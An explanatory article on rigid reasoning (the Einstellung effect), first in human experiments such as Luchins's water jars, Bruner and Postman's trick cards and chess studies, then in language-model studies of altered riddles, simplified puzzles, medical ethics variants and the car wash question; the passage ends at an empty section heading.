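# Rigidity and failure to notice atypical cases in AI model reasoning

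## What does it mean for reasoning to be rigid?

A mental set is the tendency to persist with a familiar method or category when it is wrong or worse than an available alternative. Psychologists also call it the Einstellung effect, from the German word for an attitude or a setting, and have studied it since the 1930s in arithmetic puzzles, perception and chess. More recently, researchers have looked for the same failure in language models. They take their main ideas from experiments on people, above all one that the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942.

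### The water jars

Luchins asked people to measure an exact amount of water with three unmarked jars. Suppose jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127, jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once, leaving 106, and C twice, leaving 100. This formula, B − A − 2C, solves five practice problems in a row. It also solves the next two problems, though a single addition or subtraction would too, and it fails on the problem after those.

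| Stage | Jars A, B, C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Both methods work | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the short method works | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, report the 1942 results for 79 students at Brooklyn College. On the first two problems that either method solves, 82 per cent of the answers used the long method. The long method doesn't work on the 28, 76, 3 problem, and 56 per cent of the students failed it. On the next two problems, which either method solves, 64 per cent of the answers still used the long method. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, instead give 64 per cent as the failure rate on the 28, 76, 3 problem. In the control group, which skipped the practice problems, only 5 per cent failed it.

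The effect was smaller when Luchins and Luchins repeated the experiment with 129 American students half a century later. The long method accounted for 42 to 61 per cent of answers, depending on the group, and 6 to 22 per cent of students failed the problem it can't solve. Students with less time per problem did worse than those with the full two and a half minutes. The Luchinses offer several guesses about the decline: more of the new students were taking mathematical and technical subjects, schools drill less than they did, and some students may have read about the jars in a textbook.

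In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) found that the number of practice problems affects performance, contrary to Luchins's claim that problems beyond the first make no difference. They tested 81 undergraduates who did not know the puzzle. Among students given no practice problems, 76 per cent used the short method on both problems that allow it, and 95 per cent solved the one that requires it. After forty practice problems, those shares were 7 and 43 per cent.

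The group with ten practice problems gave an odd result. Nobody in it used the short method on both problems where it was optional, yet everybody solved the problem that required it. So people can keep using a clumsy method while it works and still drop it when it fails. Luchins's 82 per cent therefore had a habit, but perhaps a harmless one. The habit produced a wrong result for the 56 per cent who failed outright.

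The familiar cue is the feature of a case that calls up the usual answer. In the jar problems, it is the sight of another problem with three jars and a target. The deciding detail is the fact that makes the usual answer wrong, in this case the numbers 28, 76, 3 and 25. An atypical case resembles a familiar category but differs from it in a way that changes the right answer. The 28, 76, 3 problem is atypical, but the 23, 49, 3 problem is not, since the usual method still gives the right amount.

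### Playing cards and chessboards

The jar results show that people fail, but not where in the process they go wrong. One possibility is that they never perceive the deciding detail. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, tested this with playing cards, some repainted in the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. They showed each card to 28 students from Harvard and Radcliffe for ten milliseconds, then for increasingly long flashes of up to one second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row. The students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but at one second they had still not recognised about one trick card in ten.

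In the meantime they mostly reported ordinary cards. Of the 28 students, 27 did so at least once, and one called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Expectation seems to matter more than eyesight. Students who saw a trick card first needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it, while those who had already seen two or three trick cards needed 84. Practice with normal cards did not have this effect. However, FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with mixed results. They concluded that their findings did not fit the idea that people resist incongruities.

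Researchers can study rigidity more closely in chess because they can record which squares a player looks at. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet asked players to find the shortest win in a position that had two. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own side's pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that the three-move win was found by half of the International Masters, 18 per cent of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, who were the weakest group but still far above the average player. When the researchers moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, every player found the shorter win.

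In a further study, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eye movements of players who had found the familiar solution and said they were looking for a better one. The players kept looking mostly at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. A magazine account of the work, *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), adds that there were five such players and that one of them, on learning that the quick win had been on the board all along, answered, "No, it is impossible." Five players is a small sample, and eye movements show where someone looked but not necessarily what they took in. There is similar evidence from the jar problems, though. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a study of attention, summarizes eye-tracking work in which people who never switched to the better method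 kept attending to the elements of the standard solution.

The chess effect also has a limit. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared positions where the familiar move was merely second best with positions where it was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided the blunder, and their attention gradually moved away from it. Similarly, the students with ten practice problems gave up the long method as soon as it stopped working. An obvious failure often breaks a set, so rigidity is more dangerous when the familiar answer is wrong in a way that isn't obvious.

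### Missing a detail, explaining it away, underweighting it

A wrong answer to an atypical case can come about in three ways, and Bruner and Postman's students supply an example of each.

The solver may not notice the deciding detail. A student shown a red six of spades confidently calls it the six of spades, with no sign of having noticed the colour. The chess players who hardly looked at the squares involved in the shorter win are probably another example.

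A solver can also notice the unusual detail and explain it away. One student, shown a red six of clubs, described it as "the six of clubs illuminated by red light". The student saw the red but attributed it to the lighting, and so still took the card for an ordinary six of clubs.

A solver can also notice the detail and leave it unresolved, giving it too little weight to change the answer. Six of the students noticed that the symbols on a card were the wrong way up while they were still calling black hearts "spades" (hearts and spades point in opposite directions). This led four of them to the right answer. The other two never reached it, although they had noticed a correct clue that should have made them reject their reading of the card.

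The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Pointing out the detail should help someone who missed it, but it will do little for someone who has already seen it and attributed it to red light.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers, which developers set by training. The model predicts each next fragment in an enormous body of text, and after each round of predictions a procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Further training makes the model more likely to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. After training, the numbers stay fixed in ordinary use.

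The prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers, changes from one use to the next. It may contain a question, instructions, a patient's notes, a few solved examples, or the earlier turns of a conversation. The model produces its answer one fragment at a time, computing each fragment from the prompt and the fragments it has already produced.

This is why it can help to have a model write out its reasoning step by step. Later steps can then build on the intermediate results in the text. Users can ask for such steps in the prompt, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers, typically by rewarding chains that end in a correct solution.

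A model's written reasoning steps are useful for studying rigidity because they may show whether the model missed a detail, explained it away or gave it too little weight. But these steps need not match the computation that produced the answer. Spoken commentary from human players has a similar limitation. The chess players studied by Bilalić and his colleagues sincerely said they were searching for alternatives, but their eye movements did not support this. Saying that a model "registers" a detail should therefore mean only that the detail leaves some trace in the written steps or that removing it changes the answer, without implying that the model is aware of it.

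### Where a set comes from

*Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition*, a paper on insight puzzles, distinguishes two kinds of mental set by their origin. A short-term set comes from repeating one solution within a task, as when people in Luchins's experiment pick up B − A − 2C over five problems. A long-term set comes from earlier knowledge, especially expertise. The smothered mate is an example, since a chess player has known it for years before the game.

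Everyday knowledge is enough to produce a long-term set. In 1935 the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box full of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making* describes the solution as emptying the box, tacking it to the wall and standing the candle on it. People found the task very hard, and Duncker thought this was because they fixated on the box's ordinary use as a container.

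A new set can also displace an old one without making the solver more flexible. Bilalić and colleagues describe a chess experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which players first solved four problems by smothered mate. Ten of the twelve then missed two shorter wins in the next position. Saariluoma then had half the players practise one of the shorter wins and half the other, and showed everyone the same position again. Each group found the win it had just practised but missed the other.

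Both origins have counterparts in a language model. Training can create a set. If a riddle appears many times in the training text with the same solution, the model becomes likely to give that solution to anything that looks like the riddle. A set can also form during a task, from solved examples in the prompt or from a conclusion the model wrote a few paragraphs earlier. Starting a new conversation removes a set formed during a task, because the text that produced it is gone, but it doesn't remove one from training, which is stored in the model's weights.

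Solved examples can help a model. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024, on mathematical problems with and without examples in the prompt. The examples improved the models' performance without changing the number of steps they took. Practice usually helps people as well. It becomes a mental set when the next case is different, but most cases resemble earlier ones, so the usual answer is often a sensible choice.

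### Rigid or merely ignorant

An error is rigid when the solver has the knowledge the case requires and uses it when the familiar cue is absent. Someone who has never learned to subtract will also fail the 28, 76, 3 problem, but that person isn't being rigid. Luchins used a control group to test for this knowledge. In that group, which did not do the practice problems, 95 per cent could solve the last problem, so a lack of arithmetic can hardly explain why more than half of the practised group could not.

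That argument relies on comparing different people, so it shows only that the practised group as a whole probably had the knowledge. The chess experiment is stronger evidence because the same players who missed the short win found it once the bishop had moved. The earlier solution still slowed them down. Bilalić and colleagues report that they took 78 seconds on average, compared with 37 seconds for equally skilled players who had never seen the first position.

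The same question arises in medicine, where doctors may miss a diagnosis because they lack the relevant knowledge or because they fail to use it. Bilalić and McLeod cite the physician Jerome Groopman, who reviewed errors in medical thinking and judged that in most misdiagnoses the doctors knew the relevant facts but fell into a "cognitive trap". This is one physician's interpretation of past cases, with no control group.

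The criterion also depends on what counts as having the knowledge. In a weak sense, every chess player who knows how the queen moves has all the knowledge the three-move win requires, and every model that can recite a medical fact "knows" it. To meet the criterion, the solver must use the knowledge in the same kind of task, with only the pull of the familiar answer removed. It is difficult to remove that pull without changing anything else. Moving the bishop disabled the smothered mate, but it also left the players with one less line to consider, so the second position may have been slightly easier for reasons unrelated to habit.

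For a language model, the simplest version of the check is to pose the 28, 76, 3 problem several times on its own, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and then pose it again after five practice problems. A model that fails both ways may just be bad at the puzzle. If a model reliably answers A − C when the problem is posed alone but sticks to B − A − 2C after the practice problems, it knows how to solve the problem, and the mental set from the practice is interfering.

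## Do models answer the famous puzzle instead of the one they were given?

Famous puzzles are an obvious way to test for a mental set that comes from training. A researcher can change a few words so that the famous answer is no longer correct, then see whether a model gives it anyway.

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the Einstellung effect in language models, shows why this kind of comparison is useful. It uses 618 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort sixteen words into four groups of four. Each puzzle contains words that suggest a false group. In one, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst in a group of gay districts. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 did significantly worse than expert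 human players, and adding more solved examples to the prompt didn't help. But a model could fail that puzzle either because it fixated on the historical figures or because it didn't know what Darlinghurst was, and a low score doesn't distinguish between the two.

A paired test scores a model on two nearly identical cases, a control case where the usual answer is right and a trap case where it is wrong.

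### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made a paired test out of 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on a Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing left to explain. The other pairs work the same way:

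| Famous riddle | Famous answer | Altered version | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each | They are a grandfather, a father and a son | They catch four fish | They are four people |
| Three girls share one umbrella and stay dry | It isn't raining | They share three umbrellas in the rain | Each has an umbrella |
| What has keys but can't open locks? | A piano | What has keys and can open locks? | A locksmith |

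The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the responses, and its marks closely matched those of a person who independently marked 240 of them. The researchers also had 100 adults at Princeton University each answer three famous items and three altered ones on paper.

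The models got 84.9 per cent of the famous riddles right and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5 per cent right, compared with 50.5 per cent of the famous ones. Overall, the models averaged 67.9 per cent and people 65.8 per cent, so they would have looked similar if only the total had been reported.

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied widely. The table's last column gives the share of famous riddles each model could recite almost word for word.

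| Model | Famous riddles, % right | Altered riddles, % right | Recited, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |

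Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the famous riddles and the lowest on the altered ones.

The marking was fairly lenient. A model that brought up a horse called Sunday still got credit, because the horse's name doesn't prevent a cowboy from leaving on Monday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned a stricter scheme that accepted only one answer per item. Under that scheme too, the models did worse on the altered riddles and people did better.

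They also coded whether each response relied on a trick, such as wordplay or a double meaning, or took the question at face value. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8 per cent relied on a trick. People's wrong answers to the famous riddles were more mixed, and 57.6 per cent took the question at face value. The coding shows that the models tended to answer the altered riddles as trick questions, but not that they were repeating the famous answer, because new wordplay would be coded the same way as the old solution.

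To test whether the models had memorised the famous riddles, the researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. They then compared how closely a model reproduced a riddle with how well it answered the famous and altered versions. An increase of one standard deviation in recall went with 43 per cent higher odds of solving the famous riddle and 24 per cent lower odds of solving the altered one, a pattern that would be expected from a mental set. But Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered 86 per cent of the altered ones correctly, so memorising a riddle seems to make the error more likely but not inevitable.

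The comparison with people is uneven because the participants evidently didn't know most of the riddles. The researchers also excluded eight responses because the person had seen the riddle before. Most participants therefore had no familiar answer to overcome. Someone who has told the cowboy riddle for years might also answer with the horse's name. The human results do show that the altered questions can be answered as written, which isn't obvious for all of them. One describes a girl holding an open book and reading it, then asks how she is using it.

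Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the models used extended reasoning. They describe switching it off only for Qwen3.5, whose long responses kept running into a time limit, while the other eight ran on default settings. The prompt also asked for a one-sentence explanation. The study therefore tests quick answers and doesn't show what happens when a model works through the problem first. Such a model might count the days and find that nothing needs explaining, or it might use the extra steps to argue more convincingly that the horse is the answer.

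### The same problem in unfamiliar words

Unlike the riddle study, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) separately tested whether models could solve equally simple problems that look nothing like a famous riddle. The models tested included several reasoning models. The researchers edited 97 well-known puzzles to make each answer obvious.

In one of the puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? With these numbers they can't, and showing why takes a proof. But if there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

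All ten models did worse on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 75.3 per cent on the hard puzzles and 19.6 per cent on the easy ones. The reasoning models scored higher on both and dropped less: OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.7 to 59.8 per cent, DeepSeek R1 from 87.6 to 59.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8 to 62.9, and OpenAI's o3 from 87.6 to 74.2.

Malek and colleagues then disguised 64 of the easy puzzles by changing the story but keeping the logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch clubs when they meet.

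| Model | Famous puzzle, % right | Easy version, % right | Easy version in disguise, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this part of the study did better when the puzzles were disguised, by 5 to 19 points. This nearly meets the criterion for rigidity, because the models solved more of the problems once the familiar cue was gone. But the results also limit how much rigidity can explain, since o1 still missed 41 per cent of the disguised puzzles, where the famous wording is very unlikely to have caused the errors.

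Counting right answers can also miss cases where a model is still following the original puzzle's solution. o1 correctly answered that the 15, 15 and 17 chameleons can all end up the same colour, but it did so by working through the original puzzle's proof and finding that it no longer ruled this out. It never mentioned pairing the purple chameleons with the yellow ones. Human markers found material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of those, o1 repeated nearly all of the original solution and gave a wrong answer, while in six it still reached the right answer.

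### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models did comparatively well in that study, but most were also newer and stronger than the others. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* by testing some models with extended reasoning both on and off.

Their test has two parts. For the mathematics part, they started with 90 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, and 130 from MATH500, a standard test collection. GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each problem, each with an unusual added condition. A stronger model, o4-mini, then checked that each variant was valid, solvable and different from the original, and a person with mathematical training reviewed the results. They kept 84 of the 1,100 variants. The second part has 80 simplified puzzles based on ten famous ideas. In one, which resembles Luchins's jars, the solver has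 to measure three gallons and has a jug that holds exactly three gallons.

A wrong answer could mean that the model misread the added condition, or that it registered the condition and then overrode it. To separate the two, Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the first fifteen paragraphs of each response reflected the problem as given. They then calculated accuracy only for the responses that passed. For example, if ten of a model's sixteen responses to a puzzle pass and six of those ten end in the right answer, the model scores 60 per cent, regardless of the answers in the six responses that failed the check.

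The puzzle results for the four models that the researchers ran both ways were:

| Model | All responses, reasoning off, % right | All responses, reasoning on, % right | Passing responses, reasoning off, % right | Passing responses, reasoning on, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 74.3 | 38.3 |
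| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 74.2 | 38.5 |

Reasoning made no difference to Gemini's score, lowered Claude's and roughly halved those of the two Qwen models. With reasoning on, more than 96 per cent of the Qwen responses passed the reading check, so on this measure almost all their errors came from overriding the condition rather than misreading it.

The reading check is rough, though, because GPT-4o-mini looked for any part of the first fifteen paragraphs that resembled the correct solution, which isn't quite the same as checking that the model understood the condition. A short response written without extended reasoning may also fit entirely within fifteen paragraphs, so the judge would have seen the model's answer as well as its reading of the problem. That would make the models with reasoning switched off look better than they are. The figures for all responses avoid this problem and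 still show a large drop for three of the four models.

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 72.8 per cent of the original AIME mathematics problems and 29.6 per cent of the altered ones. On MATH500 it solved 85.5 and 30.6 per cent. However, some of the answer keys are wrong. One of the six sample problems that Jang and colleagues print is to find every x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another key gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of an expression that can also equal 1/84. A model that solves these problems correctly gets no credit, so the puzzle results deserve more weight, even though they rest on only ten puzzle ideas.

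The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning makes a model more rigid. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning, its accuracy rose from 29.6 to 51.5 per cent on the altered AIME problems but fell from 72.8 to 28.7 per cent on the originals. In o4-mini, moving from the low to the high reasoning setting raised accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems from 26.5 to 38.5 per cent. Malek and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 36 per cent on the easy puzzles, against 53 per cent for the ordinary version. It also scored lower on the disguised puzzles, 48 per cent against 70, so the famous wording can't have been its only problem.

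### How the original problem comes back

Jang and colleagues identified three patterns in the written reasoning. These roughly match the mistakes Bruner and Postman's students made with the trick cards.

Models sometimes treat part of a question as a typing error or a bad translation. When a prompt stated outright that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs, one model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. It registered the deciding detail but explained it away, much as one student who saw a red six of clubs thought red light was making the card look red.

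In other cases the model considers so many readings of a plain condition that it abandons the obvious one. This seems to have happened with an altered version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle. In the original, a breeding pair multiplies month after month. In the altered version, the pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and produced the usual Fibonacci growth.

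The model may also attend to only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones. This is closest to missing the detail altogether.

Jang and colleagues measured whether each paragraph of a model's reasoning was closer in meaning to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. Accuracy barely fell until about 40 per cent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. In the more advanced reasoning models, this share grew as the reasoning went on. This suggests that a model can start with the right problem and gradually shift to the famous one, so correctly restating the problem at the start of a response does little to guarantee that the model will solve that problem.

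### A refusal that never happened

Shelly Soffer and colleagues applied the same method to medical ethics in a July 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where several of them work, describes two of the cases.

In the surgeon riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is his mother, which many people miss because they assume surgeons are men. Soffer and colleagues changed the text to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. Their error came from the original riddle rather than from the stereotype it was meant to expose.

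The other case is closer to medical practice. In the standard dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and the doctor has to decide whether to overrule them. In the altered version, the parents have already consented. Many models still recommended overruling the parents.

These examples show that the failure also occurs outside brain-teasers, but they don't show how common it is. Mount Sinai writes that "some" or "many" of several commercial models failed, but gives no error rates. Textbook dilemmas are also famous texts, so a model that gets this one wrong might do better with an ordinary patient whose notes don't resemble it.

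### Is the model just correcting a typing error?

The models' answers may reflect a charitable reading of the question. Someone who types the cowboy riddle with "Monday" at the end has probably misremembered it, and a friend who knew it might well explain about the horse. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence, that a model is statistically right to expect a trick in a text that looks like a riddle. They reply that the model still hasn't checked whether this question needs one. That is a fair objection to how the model reaches its answer, but the answer could still be helpful.

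The defence is more plausible for some items than for others. A person could easily type 15 chameleons instead of 13, but it is much harder to write "permanently infertile" by accident, or to say that parents have consented when they have refused.

A charitable reader would also usually mention the correction. If someone asks about two fathers and two sons who catch four fish and have one each, the famous riddle's answer, "a grandfather, a father and a son", leaves a fish over. If a model gives that answer anyway, adding "I assume you meant three fish" gives the user a chance to object. The Princeton test left little room for this, since it asked for one definitive answer and gave no credit to responses with more than one. In ordinary use, the best reply might be to answer the question as written and mention that the riddle usually goes differently.

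Jang and colleagues tested the typing-error explanation with three versions of a hint telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions as given. Accuracy rose from 29.6 per cent to between 36.0 and 42.7 on the altered AIME problems, and from 30.6 per cent to between 32.0 and 40.5 on the altered MATH500 problems. The margins of error are between five and eight points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Even with the best hint, accuracy stayed far below the 72.8 and 85.5 per cent the model scored on the original problems, though the faulty answer keys probably account for some of that gap. For this one model, mistaking alterations for typing errors may explain some of the failures on altered mathematics problems, but probably not most of them.

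## Do models notice an unstated fact that overrules the obvious answer?

The altered riddles included the deciding detail. Everyday questions often leave out such a detail because the person asking takes it for granted, so a model has to supply it before acting on it.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question never states this requirement, and the short distance suggests walking. When the post reached the forum Hacker News, commenters connected the mistake to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes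 described in 1969. In this context, the frame problem is the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which unstated facts matter.

People leave facts out of serious questions too. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests models with 400 requests for advice, based on situations in United Nations and human rights reports. Each request omits the circumstance that limits what the writer can do. For example, a refugee might ask how to feed a family without mentioning that they have no papers. Each request still contains a clue that the simple solution isn't available, such as an elaborate workaround for a simple problem. A model that misses the clue may recommend something the writer can't do.

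The car wash question is a much simpler case, and most early models failed it. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for the AI gateway company Opper, Wunderlich made each model choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose "walk". He then asked each model ten more times. In those runs, 33 models were never right and five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4.

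Of 10,000 people given the same forced choice, 71.5 per cent said "drive". Only seven of the models did better than that over ten runs. Some of the people who chose walking may have clicked without thinking.

Most of the wrong answers gave the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved as reasons to walk. A few came closer to recognising that the car had to be at the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

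In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly fit this explanation. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was always right, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice.

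Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works because models have learned the answer from Reddit. Some models have evidently come across it. In one poll by Opper, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended taking the car and referred to the "AI car wash test" by name. But not all models can have learned the answer, because most votes in two other Opper polls were for walking. The count was 36 of 49 in *I want to wash my car*, a poll of 50 models on a tool the company built after Wunderlich's test, and 22 to 12 in a poll of 35 models.

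### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also answer "drive" without considering where the car needs to be. In Wunderlich's first run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food causes pollution, and driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and reasons separately. In one set of 20 responses, two gave both the right answer, "drive", and the relevant reason, that the car had to be at the car wash. Four gave only the right answer, and five mentioned the reason without recommending driving.

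Even a model that always says "drive" may just favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, address this with a paired test. The trap case has an unstated constraint, such as the need to bring the car, and a change to the text removes it in the control case. The researchers count how often a model gives the exceptional answer, the one the constraint calls for, in each case:

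- p_A is the share of exceptional answers when the constraint is active (the trap case).
- p_R is the share of exceptional answers when the constraint has been removed (the control case).

Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0. A model that always answers "walk" or picks at random also has a selectivity of 0. Selectivity is 1 only if a model answers "drive" in every trap case and never in a control case.

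Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy in the two cases. It is right in a share p_A of the trap cases and 1 − p_R of the control cases, so:

Balanced accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

For example, GPT-5.4 gave the exceptional answer in 92 per cent of trials with the constraint and 31 per cent of trials without it. Its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.805. Someone who tested only the trials with the constraint would report 92 per cent and miss the over-application, in which the model gives the exceptional answer even though the constraint is absent.

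### How near is near enough to walk?

Li and colleagues first looked at how the distance and the goal combine in a model's decision. They used seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, because they needed the exact probability of each answer. From these they calculated a score:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. At +2.4, for instance, "walk" is about 11 times as probable as "drive".

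They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a trip to get coffee. For coffee, it is sensible to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, the answer is always "drive", so the distance shouldn't matter and the score should stay below zero.

| Model | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, first favours driving at | Coffee, first favours driving at | Average shift |
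|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

Every model favoured driving more for the car wash than for coffee (see the shift in the last column). But the two curves had much the same shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Qwen3-4B, for example, favoured driving to a coffee shop once it was 10 kilometres away and to a car wash once it was 1 kilometre away, as if washing a car were just a somewhat better reason to drive.

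GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to get the original question right, and it did so in all six phrasings. Yet the goal shifted its score by 2.5 points, about as much as it shifted the scores of Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-32B, which failed every time. GPT-OSS-120B differed from them in starting with only a weak preference for walking. Its coffee score at 10 metres was 0.9, compared with 6.1 and 8.4 for the other two. So it doesn't seem to have given the constraint any more weight than the models that got it wrong.

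The researchers read these scores before the model had written anything, so the curves show a model's first inclination, not what it would conclude after reasoning. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. In the current version, the ratio ranges from 0.5 to 38.2, depending on the model and how the researchers replaced the words, and they treat it only as a rough ranking.

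Refuelling a car 50 metres away gave similar curves, as did a third scenario, getting a flat tyre replaced at a shop 80 metres away. The tyre scenario's keyed answer, "drive", is doubtful because the paper itself gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of something a person can't do.

The models' trouble with the car wash question doesn't extend to every unstated fact. When the question was about carrying a large purchase home, four of six models chose the workable option at every distance. When a cheaper business didn't offer the required service, five of six did so at every price.

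### Which unstated facts do models miss?

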